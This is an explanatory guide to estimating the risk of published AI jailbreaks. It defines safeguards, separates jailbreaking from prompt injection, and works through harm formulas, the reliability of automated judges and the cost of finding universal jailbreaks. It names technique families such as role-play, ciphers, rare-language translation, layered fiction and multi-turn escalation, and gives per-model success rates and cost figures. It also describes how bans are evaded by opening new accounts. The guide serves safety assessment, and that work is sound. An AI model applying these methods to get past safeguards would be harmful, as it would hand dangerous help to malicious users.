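# How to Assess the Real-World Risk of Published AI Jailbreaks

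## What a published jailbreak is and what makes it a risk

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that the model gives help its developer meant to withhold. Some writers, including the AI company Anthropic in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), also call this a "bypass". Developers train chatbots to refuse many requests, such as those for working malware or help with a chemical weapon, and the known ways round those refusals fall into a few groups. A user can present the request as role-play, write it in a cipher or in a language that was scarce in the training data, split it into harmless-looking subtasks, or start with innocent questions and move towards the forbidden one over several turns. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that many leading models now resist most of these methods, but that people keep finding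 new ones. One crowd-sourced effort it cites collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

A published jailbreak is one whose working method anyone can obtain, for example from a paper, a code repository or a post on X. A screenshot of a harmful answer without the method does not count, and neither does a private report to the developer. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that in October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. On this account, the jailbreak was dangerous but not published, because someone who wanted to misuse it could not have looked up the method.

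### Safeguards, and how much of them a jailbreak defeats

Developers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. The first is the model's own training. Human raters score sample answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer, including refusals of dangerous requests. Developers also attack their own models with jailbreaks and train on the failures, a method called adversarial training. This method needs specific examples of failure, so developers and attackers are in what Bengio and colleagues describe as a continuing game of cat and mouse.

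Another layer consists of classifiers, which are separate, smaller AI systems that screen each request or answer and block what they flag as harmful. A user can therefore get past the model's refusal training and still receive nothing. Access controls determine who can use a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. Through monitoring, the company can search stored conversations for patterns of misuse and cut off the customers responsible. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives such monitoring as the reason for keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

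Security engineers call such an arrangement defence in depth. Because of it, saying that a jailbreak "works" can mean several different things. A technique that overcomes refusal training may still be blocked by a classifier, and an attacker who gets past both may still be banned before finishing a long task. With an open-weight model, however, anyone can download the parameters, so the developer cannot run classifiers on users' computers or ban anybody from using it. A skilled user can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, and then hardly needs a jailbreak.

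Jailbreaks also differ in how many behaviours they unblock. A narrow jailbreak unblocks little beyond one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range. Anthropic adds a weaker grade, the minor jailbreak. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin, and a minor jailbreak unblocks only requests within that margin. Anthropic rates narrow jailbreaks that do unblock something harmful as typically of low to moderate severity, "because the narrowness limits the attacker". This reasoning is sound for harms that take many steps, since someone who has to break into a network, move through it and carry data out would need a separate technique for each stage. It is weaker where most of the difficulty lies in a single step. Anthropic acknowledges in a companion post on Fable 5's safeguards that one new, hard-to-find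 flaw in widely used software could be serious in itself, however narrow the technique used to find it.

The term "universal jailbreak" has no agreed threshold. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, uses "universal" in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) for a technique that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Anthropic's definition refers to an entire class of harmful behaviours but gives no percentage. A technique that worked on 70% of hacking requests would not be universal by FAR.AI's definition, but it would still be enough for a patient attacker.

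### Jailbreaking and prompt injection

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection, which matters here because the two have different victims. In a jailbreak, the user attacks the AI system's safeguards. In the kind of prompt injection that worries most users, a third party attacks the user by hiding instructions in material the user's AI system will read, such as a web page or an email. Simon Willison, the security researcher who coined the term "prompt injection", complained about the mix-up in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024). Later that year he described an attack that Johann Rehberger had demonstrated on a version of Anthropic's Claude that operates a computer for its user. The user only had to send Claude to a web page containing a one-line instruction to download a file and launch it.

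Ordinary users can be victims of prompt injection, but they are rarely victims of a jailbreak, because a stranger's jailbroken chatbot does not affect their conversations. It can harm them only indirectly, if the stranger uses the output to commit a fraud or break-in that affects them.

Sources disagree on how to distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection. Willison's definition, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, counts an attack as prompt injection only when the application joins a developer's trusted prompt to untrusted text. Under that definition, a customer who types text into a shop's chatbot to override the shop's instructions is performing prompt injection, even if no other customer is harmed. The security vendor Pillar Security points out that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, two widely used catalogues of security threats, classify jailbreaking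 under prompt injection.

An assessor has to check what a success rate measured before using it. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker in December 2026 that includes tests of indirect prompt injection, where the attacker's instructions arrive in outside content. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers given 15 attempts compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Those figures matter to anyone who lets an agent read email, but they don't measure how easily a user could get the same models to help with a weapon.

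### From publication to harm

Microsoft advises companies to judge an incident by its consequences and not by the jailbreak technique alone, as Kumari (2026), in *Explained*, reports. For a published jailbreak to have consequences, several things have to happen in order, and the expected extra harm is their product:

extra harm = people who want to do the harm × share of them who obtain the technique × share of those who get usable output × added chance that each completes the harm × size of the harm

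The first factor is the number of people who intend a particular harm over a stated period, such as a year. The total number of chatbot users is not a factor, so the rarity of jailbreaks among users in general is only limited evidence that the risk is low. Publication mainly affects the second factor, because a technique kept confidential reaches only people who rediscover it. The third factor depends on whether the output is correct and complete enough to act on, and whether the technique still works on the deployed model when someone tries it.

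The fourth factor is the chance of completing the harm with the jailbroken model minus the chance with the baseline of search engines, existing tools and other AI models. If someone would succeed 2.0% of the time without the jailbreak and 2.1% of the time with it, the added chance is 0.001. The rating schemes of 2026 are based on the same comparison. Anthropic defines a jailbreak's real-world risk by the capabilities attackers "would not otherwise have had", and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scores severity and likelihood separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*.

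Here is an example in which every number is invented. Suppose 2,000 people want to carry out a certain kind of attack this year. Five per cent of them obtain the published technique, which makes 100 people. Thirty per cent of those get usable output, which leaves 30. For each of the 30, the chance of completing the attack rises by one in a thousand:

2,000 × 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.03

The result is 0.03 extra completed attacks in the year, or roughly a 3% chance of one more. Multiplying this by the harm per attack gives the expected harm from publication, which is $1,500 for a fraud that costs its victim $50,000 and 30 deaths for an attack that would kill 1,000 people.

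Because the factors multiply, a tenfold error in any one of them changes the result tenfold. The example gives 0.3 extra attacks if there are 20,000 would-be attackers instead of 2,000, and 0.003 if the added chance is 0.0001. Smaller errors also add up when an assessor knows each of the four factors before the size only to within a factor of three. If all four estimates are off by the full factor of three in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error is about ninefold.

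Some factors in the example could also be underestimated by more than others. The third factor is a share, which cannot exceed 1, so the true value could be at most about 3.3 times the 0.3 used here. The number of would-be attackers, the added chance and the size of the harm could each be too low by far more. Jailbreak papers usually lead with attack success rates, which bear on the third factor, the one that could be underestimated least in this example.

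The formula also leaves out any harm that publication prevents. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention researchers who publish a flaw to force a rapid fix. If the fix also stops attackers who had found the technique privately, an assessor should subtract the harm those attackers would have done.

### The two main positions

One view is that published jailbreaks add little because the output is available elsewhere and few people use the techniques. Anthropic made the first argument about the jailbreak report behind the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, writing that the capability shown "is widely available from other models". Anthropic had a product to put back on sale, and it was discussing one narrow technique, not jailbreaks in general. It regards universal jailbreaks as the most concerning category. The closest support for the second argument comes from Bengio and colleagues, who write of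 open-weight models that "many users will not have the skill or incentive" to remove the safeguards. They do not hold this view themselves, though, since the same sentence names highly motivated malicious actors as a concern.

The opposing view is that a few capable users are enough to cause serious harm, however many people ignore a published technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that a powerful jailbreak is not safe to disclose openly because "bad actors could use it to harvest dangerous information from affected models" before the developer has fixed it. They cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, whose *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* holds that frontier models have knowledge that "can help a malicious person cause mass harm". In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026),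 he says more specifically that AI agents can "provide detailed guidance on how to create weapons of mass destruction". FAR.AI tests models for developers, so it has a stake in how seriously people take the problem. Having guidance is also not the same as having a weapon, and the fourth factor covers that difference.

FAR.AI estimated that an attacker using its tools could find a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 for $58, while its search found none for Fable 5 at an estimated cost of up to $14,000. It concludes that attackers refused by one model will try another, so everyone is only as safe as the weakest capable model allows. By the same reasoning, a newly published jailbreak for Fable 5 adds little if an attacker can already get equally good answers from Grok 4.5 for $58. The new jailbreak adds risk to the extent that Fable 5 is the more capable model.

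The averages in the chain can hide the disagreement over how much a jailbreak helps capable users. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 of the 2,000 would-be attackers are highly capable. Half of the 20 obtain the technique, 80% of those get usable output, and their chance of success rises by 0.02, which adds 0.16 expected attacks. The other 1,980 keep the earlier shares of 0.05 and 0.3 but gain only 0.0001 each, which adds about 0.003. One per cent of the people then account for some 98% of the expected extra attacks. This result depends on the 0.02, which may be too high because capable people also have the best alternatives. Someone who already writes exploits professionally may learn almost nothing from a jailbroken chatbot. If the 20 also gain only 0.0001 each, the total falls from 0.163 to less than 0.004.

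## Checking that a jailbreak yields usable answers

The third factor in the chain, the share of people with the technique who get usable output from it, is the one that jailbreak papers come closest to measuring. They report an attack success rate. Researchers take a list of harmful requests, apply the jailbreak to each, send the results to a model and pass the answers to a judge. The judge is usually another AI system, and it marks every answer as a success or a failure. With n requests and up to K tries at each,

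attack success rate = requests with at least one success in K tries ÷ n

If a jailbreak succeeds at least once on 20 of 50 requests, its success rate is 40%. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that this figure counts requests, not answers. With 100 tries allowed, a request that the model refuses 99 times and answers once raises the rate as much as one it answers every time. Other researchers divide successful answers by all answers and also call the result the success rate.

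### Why rates from different papers do not compare

A jailbreak's measured success rate depends on the requests, the target, the number of tries and the judge, and two papers rarely share all four. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) tested ten commercial models on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found that a technique that wraps the request in layers of fiction succeeded 86.0% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues ran a technique of the same name on three small open-weight models and got 66%, 37% or 0%, depending on the judge.

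The choice of requests matters because some are easier to unblock than others. *ClearHarm* (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of unambiguously harmful questions and found that attacks succeeded less often on it than on earlier sets. A high success rate on a general list may therefore overstate how much a technique helps someone who wants a weapon. Some requests also need no jailbreak. In the weapons test above, plain requests already succeeded 33.8% of the time, so the fiction technique added about 52 percentage points.

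Rates vary even more between target models. In the same weapons test, they ranged from 2% for Claude Opus 4 to 96% for a small Mistral model. A model's settings also affect the rate. *Proprietary Problems*, a report by Cisco, which sells AI security products, found that the success rate in multi-turn conversations with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was about 45 points lower with reasoning mode on.

Testing a bare model is also different from testing a deployed product with classifiers around it. Suppose a technique overcomes refusal training on 60% of requests and a classifier then blocks 95% of the resulting answers. A test of the bare model will show a 60% success rate, but only 3% of requests to the product will yield an answer. Nguyen and colleagues tested bare models. FAR.AI's tests are closer to what an attacker faces, because *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* includes filters and monitors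 among the safeguards tested.

The number of tries can even reverse a ranking. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues gave a rewriting technique up to 25 answers per request and the fiction technique one, and rewriting scored 64% to fiction's 32%. When they allowed each technique at most five answers, fiction scored 66% and rewriting 16%. They also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting technique could run, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal. Conversation length also affects results, but not always in the same direction. Cisco's rate for GPT-5.4 rose from 2.74% with a single turn to 24.68% over several, while Amazon's Nova Lite was about 35 points harder to break over several turns.

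Summaries of similar contest data can differ widely. In a month-long public contest on AI agents, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%. *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports one violation per 25 chats on Gray Swan's contest platform, but also an attack success rate of 100%, which is presumably the share of agents that somebody broke at least once. In another contest, Gray Swan accepted an attack only if it worked in every test case for a behaviour, and about 7% of submissions passed. That stricter rule is more informative for a published technique, because people who copy the technique will use it on their own requests.

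### From "did not refuse" to "correct and complete"

Early studies counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Nguyen and colleagues compared this keyword check with a classifier trained on human preferences between answers and with a language model that follows the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark. They used 50 requests and three models, so each figure below is a share of 150 cases.

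| Type of technique | Keyword check | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT-style judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into a rare language | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Layered fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |

Translation ranked first among eight techniques under the keyword check and the classifier, but last under the StrongREJECT-style judge. The researchers read 50 of the translation answers and found that in 31 the model had merely translated the request back into English, which neither refuses the request nor helps with it. The models in this study are small and old, and nobody validated the judge in this setting, so its figure of 2.7% may also be inaccurate, though it is still hard to see how 96% could be right.

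Souly and colleagues designed StrongREJECT for this problem, which their title calls "empty jailbreaks". The judge first decides whether the answer is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0). It then rates how specific the answer is (s) and how convincing (c), each from 1 to 5, and combines the three:

score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) ÷ 8

A refusal scores 0. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 5/8, or about 0.63, which passes the 0.5 threshold that Nguyen and colleagues used. A vague answer rated 2 for both gets 0.25 and fails. The formula doesn't measure whether the answer is true, so a detailed and confident recipe that would not work can score 1.

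The method does well on ordinary test answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges on the same human-labelled answers, using the same language model for the five that need one. StrongREJECT agreed with the human labels 89.5% of the time on a set of 400 answers. JADES, which splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the answer covers each, did best. It agreed 92.3% of the time and wrongly accepted 5.8% of the failures. JADES's developers had built that set, but JADES also came first on a second set from a rival team.

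High agreement can hide many wrong labels. Mu's second set contains 330 answers, none of them refusals, and human labelers marked 73 as successes. A judge that gives a single overall verdict agreed with the human labels 85.5% of the time, but its precision was only 64.7%, meaning that about 30 of the roughly 85 answers it accepted were not successes. It also missed about 18 real successes, which partly offset the wrong acceptances and kept its overall success rate of 26% close to the human rate of 22%. An assessor who compared only these two rates would miss most of the judge's errors.

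The ranking of judges also changes between tests. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) tested StrongREJECT and JADES on part of the same 400 answers. They left out the partial successes and ran the judges on a different language model. StrongREJECT now reached 92.0% accuracy and JADES only 81.3%. A judge's published accuracy is therefore a rough guide at best, and an assessor needs to measure it again on the answers being assessed.

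Wu and colleagues mainly wanted to know how jailbreak graders score answers that look helpful but are false. They collected 154 answers from models that had selected, from a set of options, to give a deliberately inaccurate answer instead of refusing. StrongREJECT accepted 95.5% of these as successful jailbreaks, and JADES accepted 79.2%. The researchers' own method, SEAV, splits an answer into steps, checks each step against web sources and then checks whether the steps come in a workable order. It accepted 42.2%, which is better but still high. Nobody verified that each answer was wrong, so a few of these acceptances may be correct.

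The researchers then ran SEAV on multi-step answers that four existing benchmarks had counted as successes. It rejected 26 of 51 in one benchmark, 17 of 49 in another and 15 of 68 in a third, but none of 77 in the fourth. No expert determined whether SEAV or the original labels were right where they disagreed. SEAV also checks what an answer contains more thoroughly than it checks for omissions. In a follow-up audit of the study's test sets, only 60.3% of the relevant answers had enough detail, such as quantities or named compounds, for someone to follow them.

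*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025), by Nikolić and colleagues, measures correctness on harmless tasks with known right answers, so nobody has to verify anything dangerous. It compares a model's accuracy on these tasks before and after a jailbreak. According to Wu and colleagues, accuracy fell by up to 92% on mathematics. That is the worst case, and mathematics may be unusually sensitive because a single mistake makes the answer wrong. A jailbroken model that only has to recall a fact could lose much less accuracy. Still, an attacker who unblocks a model may get a less competent one.

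Wu and colleagues concede that developers want some requests refused whether or not the answer would be correct, and that a wrong answer about a nerve agent is still a safeguard failure. An assessor should record it as one, because the next try or the next model may produce correct chemistry. But a wrong answer isn't usable, so it doesn't belong in the third factor, which covers only usable output.

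### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An assessor who knows how often a judge errs can correct the reported rate. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the answers that really are usable (a sensitivity of 0.9) and rejects 80% of those that are not (a specificity of 0.8). If the true rate is t, the judge will report

reported rate = 0.9 × t + 0.2 × (1 − t)

Solving for t gives the general correction:

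t = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge accepts 90% of usable answers and rejects 80% of useless ones, a reported success rate of 30% implies a true rate of (0.30 + 0.8 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 14%. Of 1,000 answers, about 143 are usable, and the judge accepts 129 of them. It also accepts 171 of the 857 useless answers. More than half of the 300 reported successes are therefore mistakes, even though the judge is right about most answers.

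A small change in specificity changes the corrected rate considerably. With 0.85 instead of 0.8, the true rate would be 20%, and with 0.75 it would be 8%. If the specificity were 0.7, a useless technique would produce the same 30%. Specificity also depends on the kind of answer. The StrongREJECT judge that was right on 92.0% of ordinary answers rejected only 4.5% of the deliberately inaccurate ones. An assessor should therefore estimate specificity on answers from the jailbreak under test.

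Extra tries make false positives more likely. If the judge has a 20% chance of marking each useless answer as a success, and its mistakes are independent, a technique that never works will appear to succeed at least once in ten tries on 89% of requests. Evaluators therefore have to correct for the judge's errors on individual answers, before anyone picks the best of ten.

*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry benchmarking consortium MLCommons, introduced the Resilience Gap, which avoids part of the problem. MLCommons scores a model's safety on ordinary prompts, scores it again under a fixed set of jailbreaks, and subtracts the second score from the first. In the draft version 0.5, the average score of 39 text models fell by 19.81 percentage points under jailbreaks, and 35 of the 39 received a lower grade. Because the same judge marks both rounds, its constant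 share of false positives cancels out in the subtraction. The judge's errors still make the gap look smaller than it is, and with the judge in the example above, a true gap of 29 points would be measured as about 20.

The cancellation also assumes that the judge errs equally often on ordinary and jailbroken answers, which the translation results make doubtful. And a small gap does not mean that a model is safe. A model whose safety score drops from 60 to 55 under attack has a smaller gap than one whose score drops from 95 to 75, but it is less safe under attack.

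### What repeated tries do

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and work the next time. If a technique works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.02, the chance of at least one success in K = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Even a technique with a 2% success rate therefore works for most people willing to try it 100 times.

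Nguyen and colleagues observed this effect without any jailbreak. They sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023. With one answer per request, none of the three judges flagged a success. With 100 answers per request, the keyword check flagged success on 100% of requests, the classifier on 80% and the StrongREJECT-style judge on 50%. One of the researchers read the answers and, using an informal standard, put the figure at roughly 42%. More tries therefore uncovered real failures but also gave the weaker judges more chances to be wrong.

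Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, examined what testers can miss when they check only one answer per request. For each request, they took the model's 100 most likely first tokens (words or pieces of words) and sampled 100 continuations from each, for up to 10,000 answers per request. They scored each first token's risk from 0 to 1 as the share of its continuations that were harmful. They then selected the plain requests whose most likely first token had led to no harmful answers. For 53.1% of these on Google's Gemma 3, 68.1% on Gemma 4 and 34.5% on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, some other first token led to harmful answers at least half the time.

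Many of those openings are ones the model would almost never produce. On Gemma 4, the average risk for plain requests was 14% when all 100 openings counted equally, and 3.5% when Zhou and Wang weighted them by how likely the model was to produce them. The weighted figure better reflects what a user would see. It may still overstate usable help, because their judge checked only whether the model tried to comply. The method also requires access to the model's token probabilities, so an outsider usually can't run it on a deployed product.

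The best public figures for current products are per attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) covers 54 models and gives the chance that one attempt breaks their safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. The chemical figure is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. iAfrica adds that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, but gives no number. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work on every request, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 19% for Astra and 59% for Neon.

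If tries are not independent, the formula can overestimate or underestimate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose a technique always works on 2 requests in 100 and never on the other 98. Its average success rate per try is again 2%, but an attacker making one of those 98 requests gains nothing from trying 100 times. An attacker who learns from each refusal and changes the prompt may do better than the formula predicts.

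Monitoring and bans lower the 87% considerably. Let b be the chance that the developer bans the account after any one failed try. The attacker then needs a success before the first ban, and the chance of that within K tries is

p × (1 − q^K) ÷ (1 − q), where q = (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If each try succeeds with probability p = 0.02, an attacker has an 87% chance of at least one success in K = 100 tries. A 1% chance of being banned after each failed try lowers that to 64%, a 5% chance lowers it to 29%, and a 20% chance lowers it to 9%. These ban chances are invented, and developers don't publish real ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also says that persistent attackers may "make enough noise for security people to catch them".

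Bans help less if the attacker can open another account. At a 5% ban chance, four accounts bring the attacker's overall chance of success back up to about 75%. An attacker who is banned after getting a successful answer still has that answer, although the ban does stop someone who needs the model's help over many further steps. Nobody monitors the use of an open-weight model, so the full 87% applies there.

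An attacker also has to recognise which answers are correct. Suppose that of 100 answers, two are correct, ten are wrong but convincing, and the rest are refusals. A chemist may be able to pick out the two correct answers, but a novice who can't tell them from the ten wrong ones has a one in six chance of choosing correctly, and may discover a mistake only after spending money on it.

### The order of checks

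Testers should first replicate the jailbreak on the deployed product, with its classifiers, default settings and account rules in place. If the jailbreak fails there, a high success rate on the bare model matters mainly for people who can obtain the model without those safeguards. Testers should also send the same requests without the jailbreak, with the same number of tries, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend. Otherwise they will credit the jailbreak with answers that repeated requests alone would have produced. Testers who have the developer's permission should record whether the developer exempted their accounts from bans, since an exemption removes one of the safeguards they are measuring.

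Next, experts in the field should grade the answers. A chemist or a penetration tester can judge whether the steps are correct, in the right order and complete enough to act on, and whether the request was dangerous. The graders should not know which answers came from the jailbreak. Because their time is expensive, they can grade a random sample, which can then be used to measure the automated judge's sensitivity and specificity. The sample should be large enough to give a reasonably precise estimate. If experts find 14 usable answers among 100, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 22%. A separate measurement is needed to determine whether the usable answers contain anything an attacker couldn't find with a search engine.

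Last, instead of a single percentage, the assessor should report the share of requests with at least one expert-confirmed answer after 1, 10 and 100 tries, and how the successes are spread over the requests. The third factor is a share of people, so it also depends on how persistent they are. At 2% per try, someone who gives up after five tries succeeds about 10% of the time, while someone who makes 100 unmonitored tries succeeds about 87% of the time. Zero successes in 50 tries on a request is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6% per try, and even at 5%, an attacker who isn't banned would almost certainly succeed within 100 tries.

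## Measuring how new a jailbreak is

How much publishing a jailbreak helps attackers depends partly on how new the jailbreak was. Even if experts confirm that its answers are usable, it may give attackers nothing they didn't already have.

A jailbreak can be new in its wording, its technique or what it unblocks. New wording is a fresh prompt for a known technique. A new technique gets past safeguards in a way that no known technique does. A jailbreak unblocks something new when it gets help from a model that known techniques could not get from it. Only newly unblocked help bears directly on harm, because an attacker who can already get an answer saves at most some time and money with another way to get it. A new technique matters because developers train and test their safeguards on attacks they have seen, so existing defences may miss it.

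New wording usually matters least, though it can make an old technique work again. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, the paper behind FAR.AI's July 2026 ranking, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts that were circulating widely. In their experience, the underlying mechanism carries over to a new prompt. Many people who understand the mechanism can write such a prompt, so publishing another reveals little.

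### Comparing the technique with a catalogue

To check for a new type, an assessor breaks the technique into its parts and looks for each part in a catalogue of known ones. The catalogue should date from before publication, because compilers soon add any jailbreak that becomes well known. Timm and colleagues list 67 known types of technique. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, 21 strengthen an attack, 17 change the form of the text or convert it to another medium, and six are follow-up messages. The researchers took most of the 67 types from papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers, and devised a few themselves.

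These parts combine in more than 100 million valid ways. Almost all of these combinations are untried, so calling a jailbreak "never seen before" is a very weak claim. A part that matches nothing in the catalogue is a better sign of a new type.

Even when a jailbreak has an unfamiliar part, that part may not help it succeed. Timm and colleagues estimated what each known part contributes by comparing the success rates of combinations with and without it, and found that some parts made no difference or lowered the rate. An assessor can test the unfamiliar part the same way.

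A related calculation shows how many distinct ideas a batch of jailbreaks contains. For any two jailbreaks, FAR.AI divides the number of parts they share by the number of different parts in the two together, after setting aside parts common to every candidate. Two jailbreaks with three parts each, two of them shared, have an overlap of 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. If all n jailbreaks in a batch work equally well, FAR.AI's formula reduces to

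effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average overlap)

Ten newly announced jailbreaks with an average overlap of 0.5 count as about 1.8 distinct ones (10 ÷ 5.5). The calculation is based only on the contents of the prompts, though, and jailbreaks with similar prompts may unblock different things.

### Measuring what the technique adds

Marginal coverage measures newly unblocked behaviour directly. The assessor takes requests that the model refuses when asked plainly, runs both the known techniques and the new one on all of them, and counts the requests that only the new one unblocks:

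marginal coverage = requests unblocked only by the new technique ÷ blocked requests tested

Suppose known techniques together unblock 60 of 200 blocked requests, and a new technique unblocks 70, including 55 of the same ones. The new technique adds 15 requests, or 7.5 percentage points. Its discoverer could truthfully claim a 35% success rate, compared with 30% for all known techniques combined, but attackers could already unblock 55 of those 70 requests. With only 200 requests, the 7.5-point estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 12 points.

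The known techniques must get as many tries as the new one. Suppose they got too few, and each of the 140 requests they left blocked had a 2% chance of being unblocked on any further try. Ten more tries per request would then have unblocked about 26 requests, more than the 15 credited to the new technique. The judge's mistakes also distort a small count like this more than an overall success rate. Timm and colleagues found that their automated evaluator wrongly accepted 2.3% of failed answers. At that rate, about three of the 15 would be mistakes, even if the judge scored only one answer per request.

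Someone also has to read the 15 requests, because one about producing a nerve agent could matter more than the other 14 together, and the percentage would not show it.

A technique's marginal coverage depends on the model and on when it is measured. When Timm and colleagues tested xAI's Grok 4.3, their expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology. On its successor, Grok 4.5, the same attacks yielded none for biology but about as many as before, or more, in the other domains. Another biology technique might therefore add a great deal on Grok 4.5, though it would have added little on Grok 4.3. In the example with 200 requests, if the developer blocks every known technique and the new one still works, its marginal coverage rises from 15 requests to 70. An assessor should report both figures when the developer is likely to block the known techniques.

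### The cost of finding a jailbreak

Marginal coverage counts each request as either blocked or unblocked, so it misses a technique that makes it easier to get an answer that was already available. Severity ratings treat how easy a jailbreak is to find as a separate factor, called discoverability. Researchers have measured discoverability in dollars and hours.

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures in dollars. Timm and colleagues assembled 1,000 combinations at random from their catalogue, and one experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks systems to test them) chose 500 more. The researchers tried all 1,500 against four current models on eight requests in each of five domains, then tested the combinations that did well on more requests. To count as universal, a combination had to reach FAR.AI's 75% threshold on 72 requests in a domain.

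| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than about $14,000 |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal in at least one domain, against 6% of the random ones. Skill made success far more common, but that doesn't mean the expert made 385 new discoveries. The two searches' success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across models and domains, and Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently. Both searches used the same 67 types, so neither could have produced a new type.

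The ranking of models is more robust than the cost estimates. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, while the paper's more elaborate estimate for the same case is $206. The lower figure is presumably money spent divided by jailbreaks found. The higher one adds the cost of confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and a surcharge when the successes are near-duplicates. That surcharge is debatable, because someone who tries combinations in random order finds a near-duplicate as easily as a distinct success. For Gemini 3.1 Pro in the same domain, the estimate is $581 if the attacker screens candidates quickly before testing them in full, and about $6,200 if not. When Timm and colleagues varied these assumptions, the order of the models stayed the same.

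The $14,000 is a statistical bound that depends on how many combinations the researchers tried. If none of 1,000 random combinations succeeds, the true share that work could still be up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or as many as 300,000 out of 100 million. The bound also can't rank the models it applies to. In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, so Grok 4.5 gets the same bound there as Fable 5. A universal jailbreak in biology would therefore go beyond what the search found on all four models, but one in chemistry would do so only on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

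FAR.AI also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, and Gleave acknowledges in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that FAR.AI deliberately didn't use the hardest possible test. Franco (2026) included adaptive attacks in *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*. He ran four families of automated attack on the two models, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. A panel of three AI judges confirmed 702 harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,620 from Opus 4.8. Disguising the request in a fixed way almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that revised the prompt after a refusal, usually within one or two revisions.

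Franco's result is consistent with FAR.AI's, since a harmful answer to one request is far less than a universal jailbreak. But it shows why an assessor should test new wording before dismissing it. Adaptive attack is a known type, and the prompts it produces are new only in wording, but some of those prompts succeed on requests where fixed techniques fail.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures the same thing by how long its experts take to find a jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

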